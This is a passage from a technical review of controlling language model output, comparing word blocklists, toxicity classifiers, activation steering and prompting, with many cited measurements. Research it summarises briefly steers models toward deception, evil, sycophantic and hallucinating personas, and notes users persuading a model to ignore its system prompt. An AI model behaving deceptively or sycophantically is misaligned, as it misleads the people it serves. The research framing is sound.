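The opposite mistake is to block a word that is harmless in its context. Surana and colleagues give the example of a ban on "kill" that prevents a medical discussion of "killing cancer cells". Quotations cause the same problem, because a news report about an insult may need to repeat it.

The clearest measurement of wrongful blocks comes from training data. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a collection of English web pages from April 2019 used to train several large models. Its creators had discarded every page containing any word on the public blocklist that Gehman and colleagues used for their word filter. That list, which includes the word "sex", was originally meant to filter a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, where leaving one out does little harm.

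The list removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8%, but these pages held 21% of the text, presumably because a long page is more likely to contain a listed word. The team sorted a sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 groups by topic. Largely sexual groups made up only 31% of the sampled pages, while other groups concerned medicine, science, law or politics. The team also read a sample of removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

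The list removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. One likely reason for the gap is that the list contains a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed. The exact figures are uncertain because the team assigned dialects with a statistical model trained on tweets, and the model may have treated slang and swearing as signs of dialect.

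A word filter used during generation replaces a word instead of discarding a page, so it does less damage each time it acts. But it would probably act most often on the same kinds of text that page filters discard most often.

The list's benefit seems to have been modest. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, which excludes pages containing listed words, and tested it on RealToxicityPrompts. Its toxicity probability was 0.44 on non-toxic prompts and 0.87 on toxic ones, compared with 0.48 and 0.88 for GPT-2, whose training data had no such filter. The difference was larger without a prompt (0.16 compared with 0.33). The comparison is rough because the two models also differ in size and design.

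### How newer classifiers compare with a list

Reclaimed words are hard for classifiers too. HateCheck, a set of short test sentences, includes the harmless "We fought hard for queer rights" and the hateful "That's only natural for a queer like you". Both contain "queer", so a word list has to treat them alike. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) compares HurtLex, a public list of offensive words, with four open classifiers on HateCheck. The English test had 973 harmless sentences that resemble hate speech and about 140 hateful ones without slurs, profanity or explicit insults.

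| System | Harmless sentences flagged | Implicit hate missed | Ability to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list (HurtLex) | 52.7% | 60.7% | 0.43 |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41.3% | 15.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 |

The last column shows AUROC for the classifiers. The list gives no scores, so its entry is the average of its accuracies on the two groups of sentences. Guessing would give 0.5 on either measure, and individual human annotators reached 0.99.

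The list therefore did worse than guessing. It caught some implicit hate, but largely by matching words such as "gay" and "black", which also caused its false alarms. The version in the table leaves out very common words. Including them cut misses to 45.7% but raised false alarms to 70.2%. HurtLex is unusually broad. A short list of slurs would flag fewer harmless sentences but miss nearly all the implicit hate.

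Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard, language models from 2025 built to moderate text, separate the two groups much better than the list does. PolyGuard has a low miss rate but raises more false alarms than the list. The smaller Qwen3Guard flagged about 65% of the sentences that quote or mention hate speech to oppose it.

The test puts these models at a disadvantage because their developers built them to judge requests to a chatbot, not hate speech in general. Sabadin and colleagues also have an interest in the result, since all three are founders or advisers of a company that sells moderation software. But the models, test sentences and outputs are public.

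A word list's performance in one language is a poor predictor of its performance in another. The list missed all the implicit hate in Hindi because the test sentences use Latin letters and the list's Hindi entries don't. It also flagged no harmless Hindi sentences, so its false alarm rate alone would have made it look perfect.

### What controllers inherit from their labels

When a classifier guides a controller, the classifier's mistakes affect what the model writes. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) examined this in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, using GPT-2 Medium and four methods: further training on non-toxic text, PPLM, GeDi, and a filter that keeps the least toxic of ten drafts.

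On non-toxic tweets, PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 for tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 for tweets that mention a minority identity, with words like "gay" or "Muslim". To compare dialects, the team used pairs of tweets with the same meaning in African American and White-aligned English. Without a controller, perplexity was about three times as high on the African American English versions. The ratio climbed to almost 400 as the team raised GeDi's strength setting.

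Such extreme ratios arise partly because a few tokens with almost no probability can raise perplexity enormously. A human evaluation found smaller effects in the same direction. Crowdworkers compared continuations from GPT-2 with those from the controlled models, using 50 prompts in each dialect. All the methods reduced toxicity, but they also made the text worse, and more so after prompts in African American English. One of GeDi's continuations began "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". Raters preferred GeDi's text for staying on topic only half as often in African American English as in White-aligned English.

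Xu's team blame the training labels. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for toxic language, and many toxic comments name the minorities they attack. A classifier trained on these labels learns to treat both the dialect and the identity words as signs of toxicity, and a controller then steers away from them. The raters may also have been unfamiliar with the dialect, which could have lowered their fluency scores, but they judged the uncontrolled model's text too. The team expect the same problem in sentiment control, because sentiment datasets have similar biases.

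Welbl and colleagues found a related pattern when they retrained their C4 model on only the 22% of C4 pages that scored below 0.05 for toxicity on Perspective. The retrained model predicted all text less well, but it worsened most on text in African American English and text about marginalised groups. The original model had predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but the retrained model did worse on text about female actors.

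Human raters in this study saw almost no change in grammar, clarity or consistency with the prompt. This is consistent with Xu's result, because the raters judged continuations of ordinary web text, and an average over prompts that mostly use one dialect can hide damage to another.

Perplexity can hide such damage too. Suppose a controller discards drafts that a classifier dislikes but still accepts any given draft with a probability of at least ε. Welbl's team proved that, on texts of n tokens, this raises the loss per token (the logarithm of perplexity) by no more than

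−ln(ε) / n.

If ε is 0.01 and n is 50, the limit is 0.09, so the model could become up to 100 times less likely to write a text about some topic while its perplexity on that text rises by at most about 10%.

Nobody appears to have repeated Xu's experiment on a current model, but the bias in the scoring models persists. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that toxic-bert, one of the classifiers behind Detoxify, scores African American English as 1.8 times more toxic on average than standard American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that reward models, which rate answers during the training of chat assistants, also tend to give lower scores to text in the dialect. A developer who uses either kind of model to build or tune a controller should expect similar side effects.

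### Why most remaining alarms can be false

A toxicity classifier's flags become less meaningful as a controller gets better at its job. Welbl's team used a classifier-based filter that generates up to four drafts and stops at the first clean one. On non-toxic prompts, this simple method cut the toxicity probability from 0.44 to 0.05. PPLM cut it to 0.25, a much better result than in the 2021 DExperts comparison. The team's methods combined cut it to 0.01.

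People then rated samples of the output and agreed that the methods reduced toxicity. But after strong detoxification, they judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless. For the model trained on the cleanest 22% of C4, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

As toxic text becomes rarer, a larger share of a classifier's flags are false, even if its error rates stay the same. For example, a hypothetical classifier might catch 80% of toxic texts and wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones. If 5% of texts are toxic, it correctly flags 4% of all texts and wrongly flags 1.9%, so about a third of its flags are false. If a controller reduces the toxic share to 0.5%, the classifier correctly flags only 0.4% of all texts but still wrongly flags about 2%, so about five out of six flags are false.

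A developer who keeps tuning the controller to lower the score will then mostly remove harmless text. Because identity words cause so many of the false alarms, much of that text will be about minorities. Further tuning at that stage needs human labels.

### The case for keeping a list

A word list makes errors, but it needs no labelled text or training. Looking up a few hundred words takes almost no time, whereas DExperts at least doubled generation time in the 2021 test. However, enforcing a list by backtracking can slow generation severely when the list contains thousands of common phrases. The main burden is human work, because someone has to write and maintain a list for each language.

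A list is also easy to inspect. Dodge and colleagues could describe what the C4 list removed because the list was public and the rule was simple. Anyone who objects to an entry can delete it and know exactly what will change. By contrast, Hartmann and colleagues needed more than five million queries to audit the five moderation services. Working out which words influenced two of the services took two weeks of continuous requests. The audit also describes the services only as they were in 2024.

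A filter can guarantee that a listed string won't appear if it covers every capitalisation and every way of splitting the string into tokens. A search of the finished text can confirm that the string is absent. A learned controller usually only lowers the probability of a word. For a newspaper that must never print a particular slur, a guarantee for 50 strings may matter more than a large reduction in average toxicity.

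Someone who builds a list can also avoid some of the bias in toxicity labels. Madhavan, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *CFL*, measured how much a word itself adds to a sentence's toxicity score. They masked the word, had a language model suggest replacements, and compared the scores. A sentence that called a group of people "stupid" scored 0.92 on Perspective. With "smart" or "beautiful" in its place, the average was 0.05, so "stupid" accounted for 0.87. Replacing the group's name changed the score by only 0.04. Averaged over all sentences s that contain a word t, the effect is

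effect(t) = average of [f(s) − average of f(s′)],

where f is the classifier's score and s′ is the sentence with a replacement for t. Words that merely tend to appear near abuse get low values. With classifiers based on HateBERT, no effect for "Muslim" exceeded 0.07, and none for "Black" exceeded 0.05. The team used the values to fine-tune a model, but they could equally help to decide which words belong on a list.

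The most important reason to keep a word list in experiments is to show what a learned controller adds. A controller that needs two extra models isn't worth the extra computation if it removes no more toxicity than a list.

This comparison can overstate how well the list works, because classifiers also react strongly to familiar words. When a filter blocks "stupid", the model may write a less common insult that a classifier scores too low. The scores would then improve more than human readers' ratings. The same weakness can inflate the scores of learned controllers. Hartvigsen's team used HateBERT to steer GPT-3 towards text that the classifier considered harmless after hateful prompts, and towards text that it considered toxic after harmless ones. The steering lowered human ratings of harm after hateful prompts from 3.75 to 2.97 on a scale of 1 to 5, but across both kinds of prompt it raised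 the share of sentences that the classifier misclassified from 16.8% to 26.4%.

### Checking whether a controller does more than avoid words

To measure how much a learned controller adds, it should be compared with a word filter and the uncontrolled model, using the same prompts and sampling settings. The toxic continuations should then be split into those that contain a listed word and those that don't. The results below are invented and assume 1,000 continuations from each system.

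| Controller | Toxic, with a listed word | Toxic, without a listed word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Word filter | 0 | 34 | 34 |
| Controller A | 4 | 30 | 34 |
| Controller B | 10 | 8 | 18 |

The filter removes all 40 continuations with a listed word, but 14 of them become toxic text without one. Controller A gives nearly the same result, so it is little more than a word filter that uses more computation. Controller B removes more than half of the toxic text that never contained a listed word, which no version of this list could do. The table reports toxic text without listed words as a share of all continuations. A share of only the continuations without listed words would be misleading, because each controller changes which continuations belong to that group.

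Four further steps make the check more reliable:

1. Extend the list. Controller B may simply avoid offensive words that the list lacks. Compare word frequencies with and without the controller, add the words that it suppresses most, and run the filter again on new prompts. If the filter then nearly matches the controller, the controller's advantage was its vocabulary.
2. Score the text with a second classifier that learned from implicit toxicity. *IF-GUIDE*, which detoxifies a model by tracing toxicity back to its training data, did this with a classifier fine-tuned on ToxiGen. By that measure, the method cut the toxicity probability from 0.563 by a factor of 2.4, while simply removing toxic training text cut it only to 0.410.
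3. Have people label continuations without listed words, and report threats separately from profanity, because a word filter hardly affects threats.
4. Test harmless prompts about medicine, prompts that quote abuse, and prompts that mention minorities or use their dialects. Compare the quality of the continuations with and without each controller, and report each group separately.

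## Controlling instruction-tuned models

Most of the experiments described so far used base models, so their results may not hold for the instruction-tuned models that most people use. A controller could lose its effect after instruction tuning, or be unnecessary if a plain instruction is enough.

### The same models before and after instruction tuning

Macocco and colleagues ran the most direct test. They used three sizes of Qwen3 (0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters) and SmolLM3-3B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. They compared prompting and fine-tuning with three kinds of activation steering:

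- ITI (inference-time intervention) trains a classifier to separate activations on text that has the attribute from activations on text that lacks it. It then adds the direction that separates them to the attention outputs, at the last token only.
- CAA (contrastive activation addition) takes the average difference between activations with and without the attribute and adds it to every new token.
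- Linear-AcT learns a linear map that makes activations from text without the attribute resemble, as a group, those from text with it. It changes every token.

For injection, the team used 60 concepts: ten categories, such as "vegetable", and five members of each, such as "carrot". Each method had to introduce the concept into 1,000 continuations of generic prompts like "Tell a story". The judge model described earlier scored the results.

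Steering could add a concept to a base model's text, but whenever it worked well, the text became much less fluent and drifted from the prompt. Much of the damage was repetition. Of the three steering methods, CAA best balanced expressing the concept with keeping the text fluent and relevant to the prompt. All three were less effective in larger models. Prompting and fine-tuning produced text that was more fluent and more clearly about the concept.

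Steering barely introduced the chosen concepts into the text of instruction-tuned models. Most continuations were indistinguishable from the uncontrolled model's. Asked to "Imagine a world", a steered model described one competently but left out the concept. Its fluency score was close to the maximum, mainly because steering had changed so little.

The experiment doesn't explain this resistance. Instruction tuning teaches a model to stick to the request, and a request for a story doesn't mention carrots, so the training may work against the steering. But tuned models don't resist every internal change. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports that when models chose which software tool to call, replacing internal activations changed the logits of tuned models more than those of base models. Choosing a tool, however, is a much narrower task than writing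 a story.

The ranking reversed when the task was to remove toxicity. All three steering methods removed more of it than prompting or fine-tuning did, often by a wide margin. Macocco's team tested the methods on prompts engineered to provoke toxic text. For the prompting method, they added a request before each prompt, such as to "refrain from saying anything harmful". For fine-tuning, they trained on 455 highly toxic openings with harmless continuations. Steering was again weaker on instruction-tuned models than on base models, but it usually reduced toxicity at least mildly.

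The team tried to remove only toxicity and injected only everyday concepts such as animals, clothes and sports, so the reversal may not hold for style or sentiment. They also used simple instructions and switched off the models' reasoning mode. They acknowledge that automatically optimised prompts might remove more toxicity.

### Where steering falls behind prompting

The result for injection agrees with AxBench, a 2025 benchmark that tests 500 concepts. A judge model gives each reply 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (C), for following the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

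3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

which is zero if any of the three is zero. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, list the original results for two instruction-tuned Gemma models.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | not given |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on (LoRA) | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Trained steering direction (ReFT-r1) | 0.509 | 0.630 |
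| Average difference, as in CAA | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |

The lowest score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.151 means that at least 85% of replies scored zero on at least one of the three measures. However, AxBench covers only injection and, as *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out, checks for side effects only through fluency and instruction following. A method could score well and still make a model less accurate or less safe.

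Results also depend on the kind of attribute. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours by adding an average difference in activations at one layer. GPT-4.1 rated how strongly each reply showed the behaviour on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
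| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can amplify a disposition the model already has but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. The figures fit that conclusion. Steering had a small lead over prompting on personality, but across all behaviours its replies averaged 44.0 for relevance to the question and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 80 and 88 for prompting. These averages cover all trials, so they may include strength settings that nobody would use in practice, but the gap in relevance is too large to call the two methods tied.

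The experiment also shows why developers need to test the strength setting. As strength rose, the behaviour became more pronounced and then faded, while coherence and relevance only fell. The distance between the positive and negative examples inside the model did not predict how well a behaviour could be steered (the correlation was −0.045), so developers can't use it to choose a setting without generating text. Vectors built from more examples tolerated stronger settings.

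### Steering methods that match or beat prompting

Several methods published in 2026 report better results. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, started by measuring what a prompt does inside a model. They fed a model the same reply twice, once after the plain question and once after the question with an added instruction, and subtracted the activations. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas CAA adds the same vector everywhere. Their method imitates the uneven pattern:

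new activation = h + α · λ(h) · z, with λ(h) = max(0, w · h + b),

where h is the current activation, z is the steering direction and α is the overall strength. The function λ decides from the activation itself how much a token needs. Training adjusts z, w and b so that the steered activations match those of a successfully prompted model.

The team tested the method on evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas. The table shows how strongly the text expressed each trait, on a scale from 0 to 100, at the same average coherence as prompting.

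| Instruction-tuned model | Average difference, one layer | Imitating a prompt, all layers | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.9 | 92.5 | 91.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2 | 96.4 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8 | 83.9 | 71.6 |

Comparing the methods at equal coherence is fairer than comparing trait scores alone. The imitation method clearly beat prompting on Qwen and roughly tied with it on the two Llama models. These results also show that instruction-tuned models can be steered, and that earlier attempts failed partly because they used simple vectors. However, the method learns from replies to a prompt that already works, so it can't help with an attribute that no prompt can produce.

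Jin and colleagues went further and trained a network called FLAS to do the steering. It reads a description of the concept and moves the activation in three steps, recalculating the direction each time. In symbols, each step is

h(k+1) = h(k) + (T/3) · v(h(k), t(k), c),

where c is the description, t(k) marks the progress through the steps and T sets the strength. The network v has 98 million trained parameters for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma and 255 million for the 9-billion one. After training on about 16,000 concepts, it can steer towards new ones without further training.

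| AxBench comparison | Gemma-2-2B: steering | Gemma-2-2B: prompting | Gemma-2-9B: steering | Gemma-2-9B: prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating a prompt | 0.871 | 0.731 | 1.120 | 1.075 |
| FLAS, new concepts | 1.015 | 0.762 | 1.113 | 1.091 |

Both methods beat prompting clearly on the small model but only slightly on the larger one. The imitation method's replies on the small model were noticeably less relevant to the question than prompted ones. Prompting gains more from the larger model than either steering method does, and Macocco's team likewise found that prompting improved with model size while steering got weaker. Prompting could well beat both methods on a much larger chat model, but neither study tested one.

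FLAS also needs a lot of training data. It outperformed prompting only once its training set reached somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts. A company that wants to control one attribute would find it far easier to add a sentence to the prompt.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, kept the simple added vector but cleaned it first. Their method, CCS, removes the parts of the vector along which other concepts vary more than the target does, such as an incidental topic or writing style. These are the results for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B:

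| Method | AxBench (0 to 2) | Truthfulness | Personality | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controller | 0.17 | 79.5 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Prompting | 1.03 | 71.9 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| CAA | 0.48 | 84.8 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| CCS | 0.84 | 92.2 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

The last three columns are on a scale of 0 to 100. For personality and emotion, the team counted only settings that kept both fluency and adherence to the prompt above 85%, so broken text can't explain the high scores. CCS also beat prompting on personality, emotion and truthfulness in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, but prompting scored higher on AxBench in all three models.

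Even plain CAA raised the emotion score from 23.2 to 78.9, which is evidence that instruction tuning doesn't make models immune to steering. Macocco's experiment probably failed almost completely partly because its concepts were topics. CAA also did poorly on topics in the table above, where it got less than half of prompting's AxBench score. A model can sound sad while doing whatever the user asked, but it can't easily bring up a topic like carrots without straying from the request.

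The comparison with prompting is somewhat uneven because Xenos and colleagues tuned the steering methods separately for each concept, whereas prompting used one short instruction. The truthfulness instruction gave Gemma a worse score than no instruction, and a better one might have closed some of the gap. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), whose full title claims that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, has the same imbalance. It uses the best of many strengths for each feature, while its prompts have no setting to adjust.

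Steering may have an advantage over prompting in long conversations. Xenos's team steered Qwen3-8B towards five AxBench concepts over 20 turns. At the start, 93% of replies under CCS were both fluent and about the concept, compared with 91% under a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation). By the last turn, the figures were 80% and 71%. CAA fell from 36% to 10% as the model began to repeat itself. Five concepts are too few to show how general this is, and repeating the instruction every few turns might improve the system prompt's results.

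### Adding a controller to a prompt

A developer can use a prompt and a controller together. Heyman and Vandeputte tested this combination on formatting instructions that a program can check, such as writing a set number of sections. Used alone, the best version of their steering method beat the prompt on two of four models but did much worse than the prompt on Gemma-2-9B. A single-layer version combined with the prompt beat the prompt alone on all four models.

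| Model | Instructions followed: prompt | Prompt and steering | Coherence: prompt | Prompt and steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 72.5% | 89.8% | 84.6 | 82.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 66.8% | 83.2% | 88.6 | 84.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.8% | 85.5% | 81.5 | 75.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.7% | 93.1% | 94.8 | 94.6 |

Mistral gained the most and also lost the most coherence. On Gemma-2-9B, the gain was almost free.

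The same approach works for toxicity. Suau and colleagues combined AURA, which dampens neurons that respond to toxic text, with instructions to be polite or harmless. In Falcon-7B-instruct, the instructions alone cut toxicity by a factor of 1.28 on average. Adding AURA raised the factor to 2.35, or to 2.94 with the best instruction. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 12.2 to 13.1. Most of the combined effect probably comes from AURA, which had cut toxicity by a factor of 2.1 in the base Falcon-7B without any instruction.

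AURA also offers some protection when the instruction is hostile. Prompts that told the model to be offensive raised its toxicity by a factor of 1.58 on average. AURA halved this raised toxicity, bringing it below the model's level with no instruction and no controller. An operator who relies only on a system prompt asking for politeness has no such protection if a user persuades the model to ignore it.

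Checking the user's prompt for toxic language isn't enough either. In *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that the inoffensive prompt "So, I'm starting to think she's full" led Mistral-7B to swear. They test a controller that finds the directions in the last layer to which toxic words are most sensitive and removes part of the activation along them. Despite the title, they don't test whether a safety instruction would have prevented the swearing.

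That controller lowered the average toxicity score from 50.4% to 31.4% in the base Mistral-7B and from 39.3% to 25.9% in a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. The relative reductions are similar (38% and 34%), so this kind of removal seems to still work after instruction tuning. It did more damage to the tuned model, though, raising perplexity by 36%, compared with 19% in the base model. Singh's team used a slightly higher strength on the tuned model, which may explain part of the difference.

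### Asking a model not to use a word

An instruction can also replace a word filter. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, tested this with 194 cards from the Italian edition of Taboo, a game in which a player describes a word without using several closely related words. They counted a description as valid only if it avoided both the forbidden words and other forms of them.

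| Method | Gemma-3-4B | gpt-oss-20b, reasoning | gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden words not mentioned | 34.0% | not given here | 24.7% |
| Instruction to avoid them | 91.2% | 97.4% | 72.2% |
| Tokens banned in advance | 98.5% | 92.3% | 82.5% |
| Backtracking | 96.4% | 87.1% | 82.0% |
| Sparse autoencoder steering | 55.7% | not tested | not tested |

Reasoning made the instruction much more reliable. With reasoning, gpt-oss-20b still wrote related forms of the forbidden words, but never the exact words listed. In almost all the remaining failures under the two bans, the model revealed the word on the card, which neither ban covered. Enforcement was still safer than instruction for keeping out the forbidden words.

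Steering away from the forbidden concepts was far worse at keeping out forbidden words than naming the concepts in the prompt. The steered descriptions were easier to guess from, and Candussio's team suggest this is because steering preserves useful associations that a ban destroys. A simpler explanation is that many of these descriptions still contained forbidden words, which are the best clues.

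Naming the words clearly helped overall in this test, since valid descriptions from Gemma rose from 34% to 91%. But naming a word can backfire in individual cases. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with an obvious one-word answer and told it not to use that word. The chance of a violation depended on P, the probability of the word without the ban:

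chance of violation = 1 / (1 + exp(2.95 − 2.76 · P)).

That is about 5% for a word the model was unlikely to write anyway, 17% for a word with P = 0.5 and 45% for a near-certain word. An instruction is least reliable for the words a model is most likely to write. The test is unusually hard, because a model that must name the capital of France in one word has no good alternative to "Paris", whereas in ordinary writing it could rephrase the sentence.

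Rana then checked whether mentioning the forbidden word had made it more likely. It had in 27% of the questions on which the model's most likely answer broke the ban, and in 13% of those on which it complied. In most failures, the instruction lowered the word's probability, but by too little. For words with a probability of at least 0.8 without the instruction, the average drop was 0.90 when the model complied and 0.19 when it failed. Compliant and failed cases diverged in the last six of the model's 28 layers, where feed-forward layers promoted the forbidden word more strongly in the failures.

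The closest evidence for the leading commercial models comes from a test that banned letters rather than words. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) asked 15 models to write without a given letter and sorted the failures by cause. GPT-5.5 had 58 failures, but 50 of them were refusals in which the explanation happened to contain the letter. Claude 4.7 Opus had 146 failures, including 72 real attempts that went wrong, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 628, including 566 such attempts. The counts show that models differ widely and that a simple search for the forbidden string can count a refusal as a failed attempt. They don't give a compliance rate, however, and avoiding a letter is much harder than avoiding a word.

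On a service that doesn't allow token bans, the draft-and-discard method can catch replies that ignore the instruction. If 9% of replies break the rule and attempts are independent, one retry cuts the failure rate to less than 1%. But Rana's results show that failures cluster on particular prompts, so the same prompt may fail repeatedly. After two or three attempts, it makes more sense to change the request so that the sentence no longer needs the word.
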